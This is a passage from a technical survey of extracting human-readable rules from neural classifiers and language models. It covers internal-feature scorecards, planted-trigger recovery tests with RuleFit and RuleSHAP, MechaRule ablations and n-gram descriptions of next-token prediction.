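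Some variables may mostly restate the classifier's answer. J-Miner removes "positive" and "negative" from the candidates but keeps "happy" and "bad". Gao and colleagues provide some evidence against this by using only the earliest layer in their range. At that layer, the readout at the position where the classifier gives its answer matched the final answer in only 55 to 60 per cent of cases on three tasks. Rules about the readouts at the text's own tokens already had a fidelity of 83 to 89 per cent. Evidence for the answer was therefore available at those tokens before the answer was available at the end, though the tokens could themselves hold an early answer.

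### Shared mistakes and deleted words

The error-following scores given earlier, 66.2 per cent for internal features and 50.9 per cent for words, come from 281 test inputs that the classifiers got wrong. With two possible answers, a coin toss would reproduce half of the errors, so the score for words is no better than chance. The internal scorecards matched the classifiers about 90 per cent of the time on inputs that the classifiers got right, so these scorecards are much less reliable on the errors, which an auditor would most want explained.

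Gao and colleagues also refitted the weights to the true labels, keeping the same 16 variables. These scorecards still reproduced 63.7 per cent of the classifiers' errors, almost as many as the scorecards fitted to the classifiers' answers. Most of the shared mistakes therefore come from the variables rather than from imitating the classifier's final decision. If a classifier's "hate" variable is wrongly high for a harmless comment, a rule that uses that variable will probably make the same mistake as the classifier.

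Gao and colleagues also tested whether the rules could predict how a classifier's score would change when words were deleted. For each text, they took the variable that contributed most to the score and deleted the words where the lens had read it. This should lower the classifier's own score if the variable had a positive weight and raise it if the weight was negative. As a control, they deleted the same number of words at random.

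In one comment that the classifier labeled toxic, the lens produced "hate" at the words "dark" and "shameless". Deleting those two words changed the classifier's score from +7.00 to −6.13 and the scorecard's from +4.24 to −1.31, so both labels changed to "not toxic". Deleting "won" and "best" instead changed neither label.

Over all six tasks, the score moved in the predicted direction after 61 per cent of targeted deletions and 48 per cent of random ones. The rules clearly locate words that matter to the classifier, but the prediction still failed in about four cases out of ten. The test also excluded more than a third of the texts, for example when no variable was on or when the deletion would have removed at least half the text. It doesn't isolate one variable either, since the deletion in the "hate" example switched off three others as well.

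### A variable named "amazing"

When a variable was on, the word it was named after appeared in the text in only 9.8 per cent of cases on average. The tweet about *Twilight* contains "bad" but neither "worse" nor "amazing". The name "amazing" refers to a state of the network, which an emphatic "soooo" can produce even in a complaint. In a rule, "not 'bad'" means only that "bad" did not appear in the readouts. The text may still contain the word, and it need not say that anything is good.

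Gao and colleagues measured how much this matters by separating the two kinds of activation and refitting the scorecards.

| When a variable counts as on | Mean fidelity |
|---|---|
| Whenever its name is in the readouts | 88.8% |
| Only if its name is not in the text | 88.6% |
| Only if its name is also in the text | 63.3% |

Almost all of the useful information comes from activations where the word that names the feature is absent from the text. Scorecards limited to literal matches did worse than those with 16 ordinary words. On tweet sentiment and toxicity, they also did worse than always giving the most common answer. A person who looked for the features' names in the text would therefore lose most of the advantage of internal features.

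Looking at the words where the lens found a variable only partly helps a reader understand it, because some of the information is at punctuation marks. When Gao and colleagues ignored readouts from tokens without letters or digits, fidelity fell from 84.3 to 80.5 per cent on tweet sentiment and from 90.5 to 84.7 per cent on toxicity. A full stop may carry the network's summary of the sentence before it, but a reader can't learn what that summary contains by looking at the full stop.

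### Predicting the variables from the text

Gao and colleagues also tried to make the rules usable without the original classifier. They trained a smaller network with 33 million parameters to predict from the text which of the 16 variables would be on. They then fed its predictions into the original scorecard without changing the weights.

The small network predicted all 16 variables correctly on only 18.4 per cent of texts and made 3.7 errors on average. But the scorecard's mean fidelity rose from 88.8 to 91.1 per cent. The researchers then trained a second version that also learned to match the classifier's answers. This raised fidelity to 93.3 per cent but made the predictions of the variables worse, lowering macro-F1 from 0.686 to 0.655.

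Errors in the variables don't always change the answer. The scorecard gives the *Twilight* tweet a score of −2.255, so errors would have to add more than 2.255 to make it positive. The first version of the small network got half of the 16 variables wrong. It missed "amazing" and switched on seven extra negative variables. These errors lowered the score to −8.782, so the answer still matched the classifier's but looked much more certain.

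The same thing happened across the test set. When errors changed the score, they moved it towards the classifier's answer 86 per cent of the time for the first version and 91 per cent for the second. The small network seems to have partly learned to recognize the likely answer and then predict variables that fit it. Gao and colleagues note that earlier research found a similar problem, called label leakage, in concept bottleneck models, which pass their predictions through a layer of named concepts.

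Here fidelity increases while the explanation gets worse. A user would see a scorecard of named variables and a sum leading to the right answer, but several of the variables would not match what happened inside the classifier. A plain network of the same size, with no variables or rules, reached 92.8 per cent, which was not significantly different from 93.3 on any task. The scorecard therefore adds little evidence about how the classifier reached its answer. The small network is also no easier to read than the one it replaces.

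### How much readability the extra fidelity costs

Choosing an internal feature involves a smaller version of the same trade-off. Gao and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens and a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. They used four tasks and 16 variables for each.

| Source of the variables | Mean fidelity | Variables named by a complete English word |
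|---|---|---|
| Words in the text | 68.0% | all |
| Jacobian lens | 89.9% | 63 of 64 |
| Logit lens | 90.8% | 24 of 64 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 91.7% | none |

Many of the names the logit lens gave were fragments such as "pekt" or tokens from other scripts, while a sparse autoencoder's features have only numbers until someone works out what they represent. Accepting slightly lower fidelity to get names seems reasonable, but a familiar name can mislead because a label like "amazing" looks as if it needs no explanation, whereas "Feature 4,112" makes it obvious that a person has to investigate further.

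Rules over internal features can work across languages, which rules over words cannot easily do. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) labels a text toxic if any of a few sparse-autoencoder features is active at any token. Features selected on English text also worked well in many other languages, especially in the larger models, whereas a list of English insults would not. Researchers can trace each toxic label to a feature, a layer and a token. The rule detects toxic text directly rather than imitating a separate classifier, so its scores do not measure fidelity.

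For an auditor who can run the classifier, a short rule over internal features is probably the better tool. It reduces thousands of activations to five or 16 variables, and the auditor can check which words activate each one. If the "hate" variable responds to "dark" and "shameless", the auditor can test whether those words also make harmless comments look toxic. Someone who has only the text cannot use the rule this way, so the relevant score for them is the fidelity of the grounded version, which was 63.3 per cent for literal names rather than 88.8.

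Better grounding may narrow the gap. For graph networks, Geng and colleagues extracted rules that fit recognizable pieces of the data, which improved fidelity after grounding by more than 20 per cent on average over earlier methods. A method for text could similarly favour internal features that a short list of phrases can reproduce, even if other features match the classifier slightly better.

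## Do extracted rules name the causes of a model's behaviour?

In the earlier example of reviews in which "tedious" and "overlong" nearly always occur together, rules about either word have about the same fidelity. Suppose the two words always occur together, and a network labels the reviews that contain them negative and all others positive. Four rules about the two words then have perfect fidelity:

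| Label the review negative if it contains | Both words | Neither word | Only "tedious" | Only "overlong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tedious" | negative | positive | negative | positive |
| "overlong" | negative | positive | positive | negative |
| both words | negative | positive | positive | positive |
| either word | negative | positive | negative | negative |

If "tedious" and "overlong" always occur together in the reviews, a rule that uses only "tedious" and a rule that uses only "overlong" fit the data equally well. The rules differ only on reviews that contain one word without the other, and the data has no such reviews. If the network responds to "tedious" and ignores "overlong", only the first rule names the cause, but collecting more reviews of the same kind will never reveal this. With three words that always occur together, 64 different rules would fit equally well.

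Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that a misleading explanation can combine several permitted features to reconstruct a forbidden one, much as a postcode can indicate race. They let six law students question their bail classifier, for example about how its predictions differed by race. Only one said they would trust it, whereas most students who saw a single misleading rule set said they would. Such questioning helps only if the user thinks to ask about the right feature.

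Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that observing a model supports claims about correlation, but claims about causes require an intervention. They add that nobody can separate two concepts, such as sentiment and topic, if they always vary together in the data. J-Miner's word deletions are one simple intervention. Researchers have also changed activations inside the network, and planted known rules in a model's behaviour to see whether extraction recovers them.

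### Planting a rule and trying to recover it

When researchers plant a rule, they know the right answer in advance. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) used partly synthetic data to test whether methods that highlight important words could reveal shortcuts in text classifiers. Some settings that earlier evaluations had dismissed revealed the shortcuts better than the settings those evaluations had recommended.

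Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, ran a similar test for global rules. He asked three GPT models and two Llama models to explain thousands of topics in climate, health and gender equality. Each model also rated every topic from 1 to 5 on eleven properties, such as how common or positive it is. A program around the model added an instruction to the prompt whenever a topic's ratings met a chosen condition.

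| Type of trigger | Condition on the topic's ratings | Added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Single-feature | Commonality is 4 or less | Write one sentence |
| Conjunctive | Commonality is 2 or less and positivity is 3 or more | Write several paragraphs |
| Non-convex | Interdisciplinarity is 1, 3 or 5 | Use convoluted language |

A non-convex condition has gaps between the values that satisfy it. Here, ratings of 1 and 3 trigger the instruction but 2 does not, so a rule needs three separate ranges joined by OR.

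Sovrano scored the explanations on length, reading difficulty, sentiment and subjectivity, and had a language model rate three other qualities. The extraction methods had to identify which topic ratings affected which scores, using only those ratings and scores.

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, introduced one of the methods, RuleFit. It builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones, and turns the paths through them into candidate rules. It then predicts a score as a weighted sum of the rules, choosing the weights w that minimise

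½ Σₙ (vₙ − Σⱼ Xₙⱼwⱼ)² + α Σⱼ |wⱼ|

where vₙ is the score of explanation n, and Xₙⱼ is 1 if rule j fires on that topic and 0 if it doesn't. The first term measures the prediction error. The second makes every weight costly, so many weights shrink to zero and their rules drop out. A larger α removes more rules.

Sovrano's own method, RuleSHAP, adds SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributes to the output on average. RuleSHAP uses these estimates twice. When it builds the trees, it tries features with high SHAP values more often. When it chooses weights, it replaces the second term with

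α Σⱼ |wⱼ| / (ρⱼ + ε)

where ρⱼ is the average importance of the features in rule j, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Ignoring ε, a rule with ρ = 0.4 pays a penalty of 2.5α per unit of weight, while a rule with ρ = 0.05 pays 20α. Rules about unimportant features therefore tend to disappear.

SHAP normally changes a feature, for example by deleting a word from a review, and observes the effect. That is difficult here because an experimenter can't make air pollution a less common topic while keeping the topic the same. RuleSHAP instead looks up existing topics with similar ratings, so its importance estimates come from observation rather than new interventions.

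### What the two methods recovered

Each planted link pairs a condition with one score it affects. Each model had 14 links, for a total of 70. Sovrano counted a link as recovered only if the extracted rule had the right score, the right features and equivalent thresholds. The table gives the number of links for which the top-ranked rule was an exact match.

| Type of trigger | Links to recover | RuleFit | RuleSHAP |
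|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature | 15 | 6 | 10 |
| Conjunctive | 25 | 8 | 18 |
| Non-convex | 30 | 8 | 12 |
| All | 70 | 22 | 40 |

Sovrano reports these results as MRR@1, the share of links for which the top-ranked rule is correct. The average score was 0.314 for RuleFit and 0.571 for RuleSHAP, while ordinary decision trees recovered none of the links. RuleSHAP's advantage was largest for conjunctive triggers, where RuleFit often ranked the relevant conditions too low. Both methods did worst on the non-convex group, and their scores there may be too high because that group also included conditions carried over from the conjunctive one.

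In one successful case, RuleSHAP's top rule was that GPT-4o gives longer explanations of uncommon, positive topics, and its thresholds matched those of the planted condition. The rule's weight was about 2,006, compared with 111 for the next rule, so an auditor would have had good reason to focus on it. In most failures, the rule had the right score or direction but at least one wrong feature or threshold.

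Sovrano also checked whether the top-ranked rule fired on the same topics as the planted condition. The median MCC was 0.75 for RuleFit and 0.76 for RuleSHAP, although RuleSHAP found the exact condition nearly twice as often. A rule can therefore fire on many of the same topics as the planted condition while naming a correlated cue instead.

Even with RuleSHAP, an auditor would have a lot to check, because it produced 7,757 rules for the 70 links. The test was also easier than a real audit, because the eleven ratings included every property that Sovrano used in the planted conditions. In a real audit, the auditor could not be sure that the ratings included the property that matters.

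The triggers came from the surrounding program, not the models' weights, so recovering them does not show that the method can find rules a model has learned. Some failures may also come from the models rather than the extraction methods, because there is little to recover if a model barely follows an instruction. In Llama-3.1 8B, the link between commonality and length was weak, with a distance correlation of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.87 in GPT-4o mini.

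How researchers measure the output also affects which rules they can find. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, planted AND and OR rules to test explanations of individual predictions. When either of two cues is enough for an answer, removing one can lower the model's log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), from 4.5 to 2.8 while its probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943. Using log-odds made OR rules easier to recover when probabilities were close to 0 or 1, but made AND rules harder to recover.

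Sovrano then applied RuleSHAP to the models without any planted rules. For Llama-3.1 8B, it extracted a rule that explanations were more subjective when topics were conceptually dense, uncommon and negative. Instructing the model to write neutrally about the 173 topics that matched the rule reduced the average subjectivity score from 0.53 to 0.15. This is a practical use of the rule but weak evidence for it, because the same instruction would probably make explanations of other topics more neutral too. Sovrano describes extracted rules as "audit hypotheses" that need further tests.

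### From a rule to single activations

Testing a method on planted rules can show how often it finds the true rule, but not whether a particular rule it extracts from an ordinary model is true. Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, look for causes inside the network instead. Their method, MechaRule, has four stages. These are easiest to follow on their arithmetic task, where the prompts are problems such as "17 + 25 =", with numbers up to 299 and the four basic operations.

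1. Learn a rule for when the model answers correctly. A second language model compares correct and incorrect answers and suggests conditions, such as "the first number is divisible by 3". RuleSHAP combines the most useful ones into rules.
2. Choose varied examples that do and do not match the rule, and use a quick estimate based on gradients to shortlist activations.
3. Replace a whole group of activations with their average values and count how many answers change. Discard the group if its effect is clearly too small. Otherwise, split it in two and test each half, continuing down to single activations.
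4. For each influential activation, record which answers change when it alone is ablated, and use RuleSHAP again to learn a rule that predicts those changes.

An activation counts as influential if replacing it changes about 20 per cent or more of the answers, either among examples that match the rule or among those that don't. If one activation out of 1,024 is influential and the others have no effect, the search finds it in 21 tests instead of 1,024, with one test for the whole group and two at each of ten levels.

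One search in Qwen2-7B started with sums the model had answered correctly. Ablating a group of 475 activations left at most 1 per cent of those answers correct. Ablating one half of the group had only a modest effect, while ablating the other half was as damaging as ablating the whole group. Continuing to split that half led to a single activation whose ablation left no more than 3 per cent of answers correct.

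That activation mattered a great deal, but almost equally for sums the rule covered and sums it did not. The rule had helped to find the activation but did not describe when it mattered, so the fourth stage learns a separate rule for each activation.

| Arithmetic | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before ablation | 71.8% | 55.2% |
| Influential activations | 135 | 40 |
| With a rule at MCC 0.70 or more, held-out sums | 114 | 12 |
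| With a rule at MCC 0.70 or more, all sums | 41 | 10 |
| Correct answers changed by at least one ablation | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong answers corrected by at least one ablation | 72.8% | 48.6% |

For Qwen2-7B, 84 per cent of the influential activations had a rule that passed the held-out test, compared with 30 per cent for the smaller model. But when Sovrano and colleagues selected and scored rules on all the eligible sums, the number of Qwen2-7B's influential activations with a passing rule fell from 114 to 41. This is surprising, because rules usually fit the data used to select them better than new data. The drop suggests that the held-out result depends on which sums were in the test set.

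The last two rows of the table count an answer if any one of the ablations changes it, so an activation like the one above could account for nearly all of the 100 per cent by itself. Some of the corrections may also be luck, because there were up to 135 attempts at each wrong answer.

### Does the first rule help?

As a control, Sovrano and colleagues shuffled the labels for success and failure before learning the first rule, which made the rule meaningless. Across three models, with arithmetic and a second task combined, the real rules led to 399 activations with a rule that performed well on held-out data, compared with 124 for the shuffled rules. So a sensible starting rule helps to find activations that other rules can describe.

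However, grouping examples by the similarity of their hidden states, with no rule, led to 342, so most of the success doesn't depend on the first rule. The shuffled version found far fewer activations with any kind of rule (242 compared with 1,486). But a larger share of those rules were good, so even a meaningless starting point can lead to an activation whose effects are easy to predict.

The researchers also checked what the search misses by ablating every shortlisted activation one at a time for a single starting rule. In Qwen2-7B, ablating any one of 160 activations turned at least 20 per cent of the correct answers in one of the two groups into errors. MechaRule found 120 of these activations, including the 48 strongest, with about 2 per cent as many ablations. Ablating any one of 168 activations turned errors into correct answers, but MechaRule found only 11 of these.

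One likely reason is that removing a harmful activation corrects an answer only if the rest of the calculation stays intact. Ablating hundreds of activations together may damage the calculation so badly that removing a harmful one no longer corrects the answer. The search then discards the whole group. Anyone using MechaRule to explain a model's mistakes would therefore miss most of the activations that contribute to them.

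An appendix applies MechaRule to HANS, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Simple shortcuts give the wrong answer on some HANS pairs. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" contains the same words as "The lawyer thanked the judge" but does not follow from it. In Qwen2-7B, MechaRule found rules for 29 activations, 23 of which passed the held-out test at 0.70. In Qwen2-1.5B, 24 of 26 passed. These counts do not show whether the rules match the shortcuts that HANS was built to expose.

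On HANS, ablating activations only while the model wrote its answer did not reliably find any that mattered, so the researchers had to ablate them while the model read the sentences too. In the arithmetic experiments, they intervened only while the model answered, so those results may miss important steps that happen while it reads the numbers.

### What an ablation leaves open

The result of an ablation depends on the replacement value. Sovrano and colleagues found 135 activations with rules in Qwen2-7B when they replaced each activation with an average for that position in the text, but 50 when they used the observed value closest to the activation's average.

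Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, explain why such choices matter. They compare a true statement with a matching false one and measure how much of the difference between them an ablation removes. If a is the activation's value for the true statement, a′ its value for the false one, and v the replacement, the remaining signal is

λ = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′)

The original value gives λ = 1, the midpoint gives 0, and the value from the false statement gives −1. Suppose a is 5 and a′ is 1. Replacing the activation with zero gives λ = −1.5, which reverses the signal instead of removing it. If the average over a larger dataset is 4, replacing the activation with that average gives λ = 0.5, which leaves half of the signal in place.

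Other parts of the network can also cause an ablation to understate an activation's importance. Ahmad and colleagues found units that normally counteract an important activation, but do so less when its signal weakens. If an activation adds 4 points to the correct answer's score and another unit subtracts 1.5 in response, removing the activation also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 2.5.

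Different measures of importance can highlight different parts of the network. For arithmetic in Qwen2-7B, 37 of the 50 activations ranked highest by the gradient-based estimate were in layer 27, and none were in layers 3 and 4. When activations were ranked by direct ablation, 42 of the top 50 were in layers 3 and 4.

MechaRule treats each number in an MLP layer's output as a separate activation to ablate, but a network may store one piece of information across many of these numbers, so changing any one of them might have little effect. For example, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) describes attempts to switch Qwen2.5-3B's choice from a value in one context to a value in another. Hand-constructed directions worked no better than random ones, but a learned combination of a few directions did work.

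Even a successful intervention may not identify a unique explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several algorithms could pass causal tests on the same network, and that one algorithm could match several parts of it. Sovrano and colleagues likewise describe their results as evidence that an activation is necessary under ablation, not that it is sufficient or that the rule is the only description.

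A rule can also predict an ablation's effect perfectly without describing what the activation does. Suppose an activation raises the correct answer's score by 1 point on every sum. The correct answer leads by only 0.5 points on sums with a number above 200, and by 3 points on all others. Removing the activation therefore changes the answer only on sums with a number above 200. MechaRule could then produce the rule "a number is above 200" with an MCC of 1. This rule identifies the sums where the correct answer has the smallest lead, but it doesn't describe what the activation computes, which is the same on every sum.

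Measuring how far each answer's score falls, as well as whether the answer changes, would reveal this case, because every score would fall by 1 point. A stronger test would copy the activation's value from one sum into another. If the activation represents "a number is above 200", copying its value from a sum with such a number into "17 + 25 =" should affect later steps as though one of the numbers were above 200.

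## Can next-word prediction be described by rules?

N-gram rules predict a language model's next-token probabilities by counting runs of n tokens, called n-grams, in the training data. The simplest rule looks up the last few tokens of a text in that data and counts how often each token came next. Nguyen measured how well hundreds of such rules match a transformer's predictions, and several later studies refer to that measurement.

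### Keep, drop or wildcard

Nguyen's rules are more flexible than ordinary n-grams. A rule treats each recent token in one of three ways. It can keep the token (+), drop it and close the gap (−), or replace it with a wildcard that matches any single token (*). A pattern σ of these symbols turns the context C into a search of the training data, and the rule's prediction for the next token t is

R_σ(t | C) = (number of matches that continue with t) / (number of matches that continue with any token)

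Applied to the context "saw a tired dog", the pattern + − * + keeps "saw", drops "a", replaces "tired" with a wildcard and keeps "dog". The result, "saw * dog", matches phrases such as "saw the dog" and "saw her dog". Suppose the training data contains 200 matches, followed by "and" 90 times, "in" 50 times, "run" 40 times and other tokens 20 times, and that the exact phrase "saw a tired dog" occurs only twice, both times before "sleeping".

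| Next token | Rule "saw * dog" | Rule "saw a tired dog" | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| and | 0.45 | 0 | 0.40 |
| in | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| run | 0.20 | 0 | 0.15 |
| sleeping | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| all others | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

If the rule and the model spread the remaining 0.10 of probability in the same way, the wildcard rule's variational distance from the model is 0.10, while the exact rule's is 0.90. The wildcard rule uses less of the context, but its counts come from far more examples.

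Nguyen loosely based the three treatments on attention. Keeping a token corresponds to attending to it, and dropping one corresponds to ignoring it. A wildcard covers cases where the exact word hardly matters, as when "brown" could replace "tired". There are 13 distinct rules for up to three tokens of context, including one that ignores all the context, and several hundred for up to seven.

### How often some rule matches

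Nguyen trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on TinyStories, a 480-million-token set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. At each of about 22,000 positions in 100 held-out stories, Nguyen found the rule closest to the model's prediction and checked whether the two had the same top token.

| Rules available | 1 token of context | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
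| Keep, drop and wildcard | 30.0% | 54.3% | 68.8% | 78.0% |
| Keep and drop | 30.0% | 53.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| Only unbroken runs up to the last token | 30.0% | 52.2% | 61.5% | 65.6% |
| One fixed back-off rule | 30.0% | 48.7% | 54.6% | 56.7% |

The back-off rule in the last row always uses the longest run of final tokens, up to the limit, that occurs in the training data. Anyone with the training data could apply the rule without running the model.

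For Wikipedia, Nguyen used a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 4.4 billion tokens of training text. The closest rule agreed with the model on 67.7 per cent of tokens, compared with 43.9 per cent for back-off. The 67.7 per cent figure uses a slightly different way of picking the closest rule, based on its largest error on any single token. The same method gives 78.9 per cent on TinyStories. Extending the context beyond four tokens did not improve back-off on Wikipedia, probably because longer exact matches are rare and rest on few examples.

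Some of this agreement must come from shared mistakes. The Wikipedia model's top token was the real next token only 54.9 per cent of the time, so the closest rule made the same mistake as the model in at least 12.8 per cent of positions, which is more than a quarter of the model's errors.

### Choosing the rule after seeing the answer

Nguyen picks each rule only after seeing the model's prediction. In one held-out story, the closest rule after "Roxy loved to" used the pattern ". * loved to", and both the rule and the model predicted "play". Three tokens later, after "She", the closest rule used the pattern "loved to climb * She". The method does not determine in advance that the pattern should change this way.

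Nguyen distinguishes the form of a prediction from its selection. Form concerns whether some simple function of the training data gives roughly the same probabilities as the model, and selection concerns which function does so in a given context. The results suggest that the form is often simple, but they don't explain selection, so Nguyen calls the rules a description and not an explanation.

A large enough collection of rules can match any prediction if the best rule is chosen after the prediction is known. Nguyen gives the example of one rule for each token in the vocabulary, each of which always predicts its own token with certainty. The best rule for each prediction would always agree with the model's top choice but reveal nothing about the model. The actual collection is much smaller, but naming one of its several hundred rules still takes up to about nine bits of information, compared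 with 15 bits for naming one of the roughly 33,000 tokens directly. The choice of rule can therefore supply a good part of the information needed to identify the token.

To rule out the trivial case, Nguyen also reports the average distance between the model and the closest rule, which fell from 0.738 with one token of context to 0.274 with seven. A rule that puts all its probability on one token is at least 0.5 away whenever the model splits its probability evenly between two tokens, so such rules could not get this close when the model is unsure. The check is only partial, though, because adding rules to a collection can never increase the distance to the closest one. A collection of the same size built from unrelated text would have been a useful baseline. Some of the chosen rules also come near the trivial case. At one position in a Wikipedia article, the closest rule had only one match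 in the training set, so it put all its probability on one token.

The 56.7 per cent for back-off is therefore the fairest estimate of what a reader could predict without the model. The best rule scores 21 points higher because it benefits from both richer patterns and hindsight, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

### Twenty tokens in a row

Even 78 per cent agreement per token means little agreement over a sentence. If disagreements were independent, the chance of matching the model's top choice at 20 positions in a row would be

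0.78²⁰ ≈ 0.007

or about 0.7 per cent. On average, the rules would match three or four tokens before the first disagreement. With the Wikipedia figure of 67.7 per cent, the chance over 20 tokens falls to about 0.04 per cent.

These figures would be higher if the disagreements were clustered, reaching at most 78 per cent of 20-token stretches on TinyStories if every disagreement fell in the same passages. But Nguyen's test is also easier than generating text with the rules. Both the rules and the model were always given the real story so far, so a disagreement at one token did not affect the next. If each continued its own text, their contexts would differ after the first disagreement.

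### Predictions that survive retraining

Some of the model's predictions are much more rule-like than others. To find out which, Nguyen trained the same model five times with the training data in a different order each time. The variance of a prediction is the average distance between the five models' outputs for the same context. For each of about 6,000 seven-token contexts from the training data, Nguyen looked for a single rule close to all five outputs. The rules could use only unbroken runs of tokens ending at the last token of the context.

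Part of the result follows from the triangle inequality. The distance between two models is at most the sum of their distances from a rule, so the models' average distance from any one rule is at least half the variance. If the five models differ by 0.4 on average, their average distance from any rule is at least 0.2. The rest of the result is the empirical finding that some rule usually comes close when the five models agree.

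This holds even for rare contexts. A model has probably learned what follows a phrase it has seen thousands of times, so its predictions there should match the full seven-token rule well. For phrases that occurred only once, some predictions were close to that rule and others had almost nothing in common with it. When the five models agreed on what follows such a phrase, a rule based on fewer tokens often fitted well, as though the models had backed off to a more familiar phrase. Nguyen found nearly the same pattern on Wikipedia and suggests treating high-variance predictions as noise.

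In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared five training runs at each of several sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, to see which predictions are stable. Predictions for frequent words and function words, such as "the" and "of", became similar across runs. Predictions for rare tokens ended up less similar than they had been before training. If Nguyen's criterion also holds for these models, n-gram rules should describe them best on function words and worst on the nouns and verbs that carry most of a sentence's meaning. This is a guess, because Fehlauer and colleagues did not compare the models with rules.

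### From short rules to long ones

The rules closest to the model also change during training. In Nguyen's experiment, the model first moved towards rules with short contexts. Later, it began to move away from rules with up to four tokens of context but kept getting closer to rules with six and seven.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) reports the same drift in more than 1,400 snapshots of models in training. The models had 14 million to 12 billion parameters and included transformers and two other designs, Mamba and RWKV. In all of them, predictions correlated most strongly with the frequencies of single words early in training, then with those of two-word sequences, and so on up to five words, the longest tested.

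A possible reason is that weak patterns take more data to detect. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, observe that the correlation between two tokens n positions apart shrinks roughly as n^−β, where β depends on the kind of text. Random noise in a sample of P tokens shrinks as P^−½. A model can learn to use a token n positions back only if the correlation exceeds the noise, so the usable context grows as

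n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

If β were 1, four times as much text would double the usable context. The argument concerns the size of the training set rather than the stage of training, but it also implies that models learn short patterns before long ones.

N-gram rules cannot cover contexts as long as those that language models use. A vocabulary of about 33,000 tokens allows some 4 × 10³¹ seven-token contexts, and TinyStories has only 480 million tokens in which to look for them. Seven tokens cover only about 35 characters, but *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found that models' predictions of web text kept improving, though slowly, as the context grew to around 10,000 characters.

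The drift can also reveal overfitting, when a model memorises its training text and gets worse on new text. Nguyen trained a larger model on TinyStories until it overfitted. Its error on the training stories kept falling when it was given the full context, but eventually rose when it was given only the last few tokens. A developer could watch for that rise to decide when to stop training, without needing held-out text.

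Larger models' predictions seem to match fixed n-gram predictions less closely. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) reports that the correlation between Pythia models' predictions and five-word statistics from Wikipedia fell from 0.57 at 70 million parameters to 0.44 at 2.8 billion. But Nguyen's best-rule agreement was almost the same for models of 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The data and measures differ, but a collection of rules may be too flexible to reveal such a change when the best rule is chosen after seeing the model's predictions.

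### Fixing the rule in advance

Michaelov and colleagues avoid choosing a rule for each prediction. They approximate the model's log-probability for a word with one weighted sum,

log P(word) ≈ b₀ + b₁ log p₁ + b₂ log p₅ + b₃ s

where p₁ is the word's overall frequency, p₅ is its probability after the previous four words, and s measures how similar its meaning is to the words before it. The weights b₀ to b₃ are the same for every word, though each snapshot of each model has its own. Except in the earliest steps of training, the formula accounted for at least half of the variation in log-probabilities, and it did about as well on words that had not been used to fit the weights.

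The best fits, 86 to 98 per cent depending on the model, came early in training, when the models were still poor at prediction and relied heavily on word frequency. The fit then declined, most sharply for the largest models. The formula predicts only the probability the model gives to the word that actually came next, not which word the model would rank first.

*Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head* (Kim, Mantena and colleagues, 2025) also uses a procedure fixed beforehand. The predictor searches the input text for passages that resemble the current one, using both exact n-gram matches and approximate matches. A neural network judges the approximate matches, so a reader could not do that part by hand.

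Searching the input matters because training statistics alone miss what a model learns from its prompt, a limit Nguyen acknowledges. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tests this limit with tasks in invented languages. N-grams from eight training corpora tended to recover less of the correct answer when a task's rule differed more from English.

A network may also combine evidence from many earlier contexts instead of selecting a single rule. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) studies small transformers trained on artificial sequences in which the last k tokens determine the probabilities of the next one. It shows that two attention layers can compare the current context with every earlier one in the prompt and weight each by e^(β × overlap), where the overlap is the number of matching tokens and β here is a strength set in training.

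Suppose k = 2 and β = 2. An exact match then has a weight of about 54.6, and a match on one token about 7.4. If the prompt contains one exact match that continues with "red" and ten that share only the last token and continue with "blue", the prediction is 42 per cent "red" and 58 per cent "blue". A rule that keeps both tokens would give "red" 100 per cent, and a rule that keeps only the last would give "blue" 91 per cent. Neither rule matches the prediction, so there is no good answer to which one the network used. The trained transformers showed the attention patterns expected from this account, but that does not settle whether large models blend statistics from their training data in a similar way.

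### A two-token rule inside the network

These comparisons all concern outputs, but there is also some evidence from inside the network for the simplest n-gram rule, the bigram, which predicts the next token from the current one alone. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for a small set of weights that would reproduce bigram predictions when they set nearly all the others to zero. About 10 million weights were enough, regardless of model size, in models with up to a billion parameters. The predictions of these subnetworks had a correlation above 0.95 with bigram predictions, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for the full models.

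Finding a set of weights that reproduces bigram predictions is weak evidence by itself, because Chang and Bergen also found one in an untrained network, although it matched less well. Their ablations are stronger evidence. Removing the bigram weights from a trained model made it repeat a single common token, while removing the same number of random weights from the same layers had almost no effect. The bigram weights also remained long after the full model's predictions had come to depend on longer contexts, which suggests that the model builds on the bigram rule instead of replacing it. However, a set of 10 million weights is not a readable rule, and this result covers only the shortest of the patterns that Nguyen tested.

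## What rules does an attention head follow?

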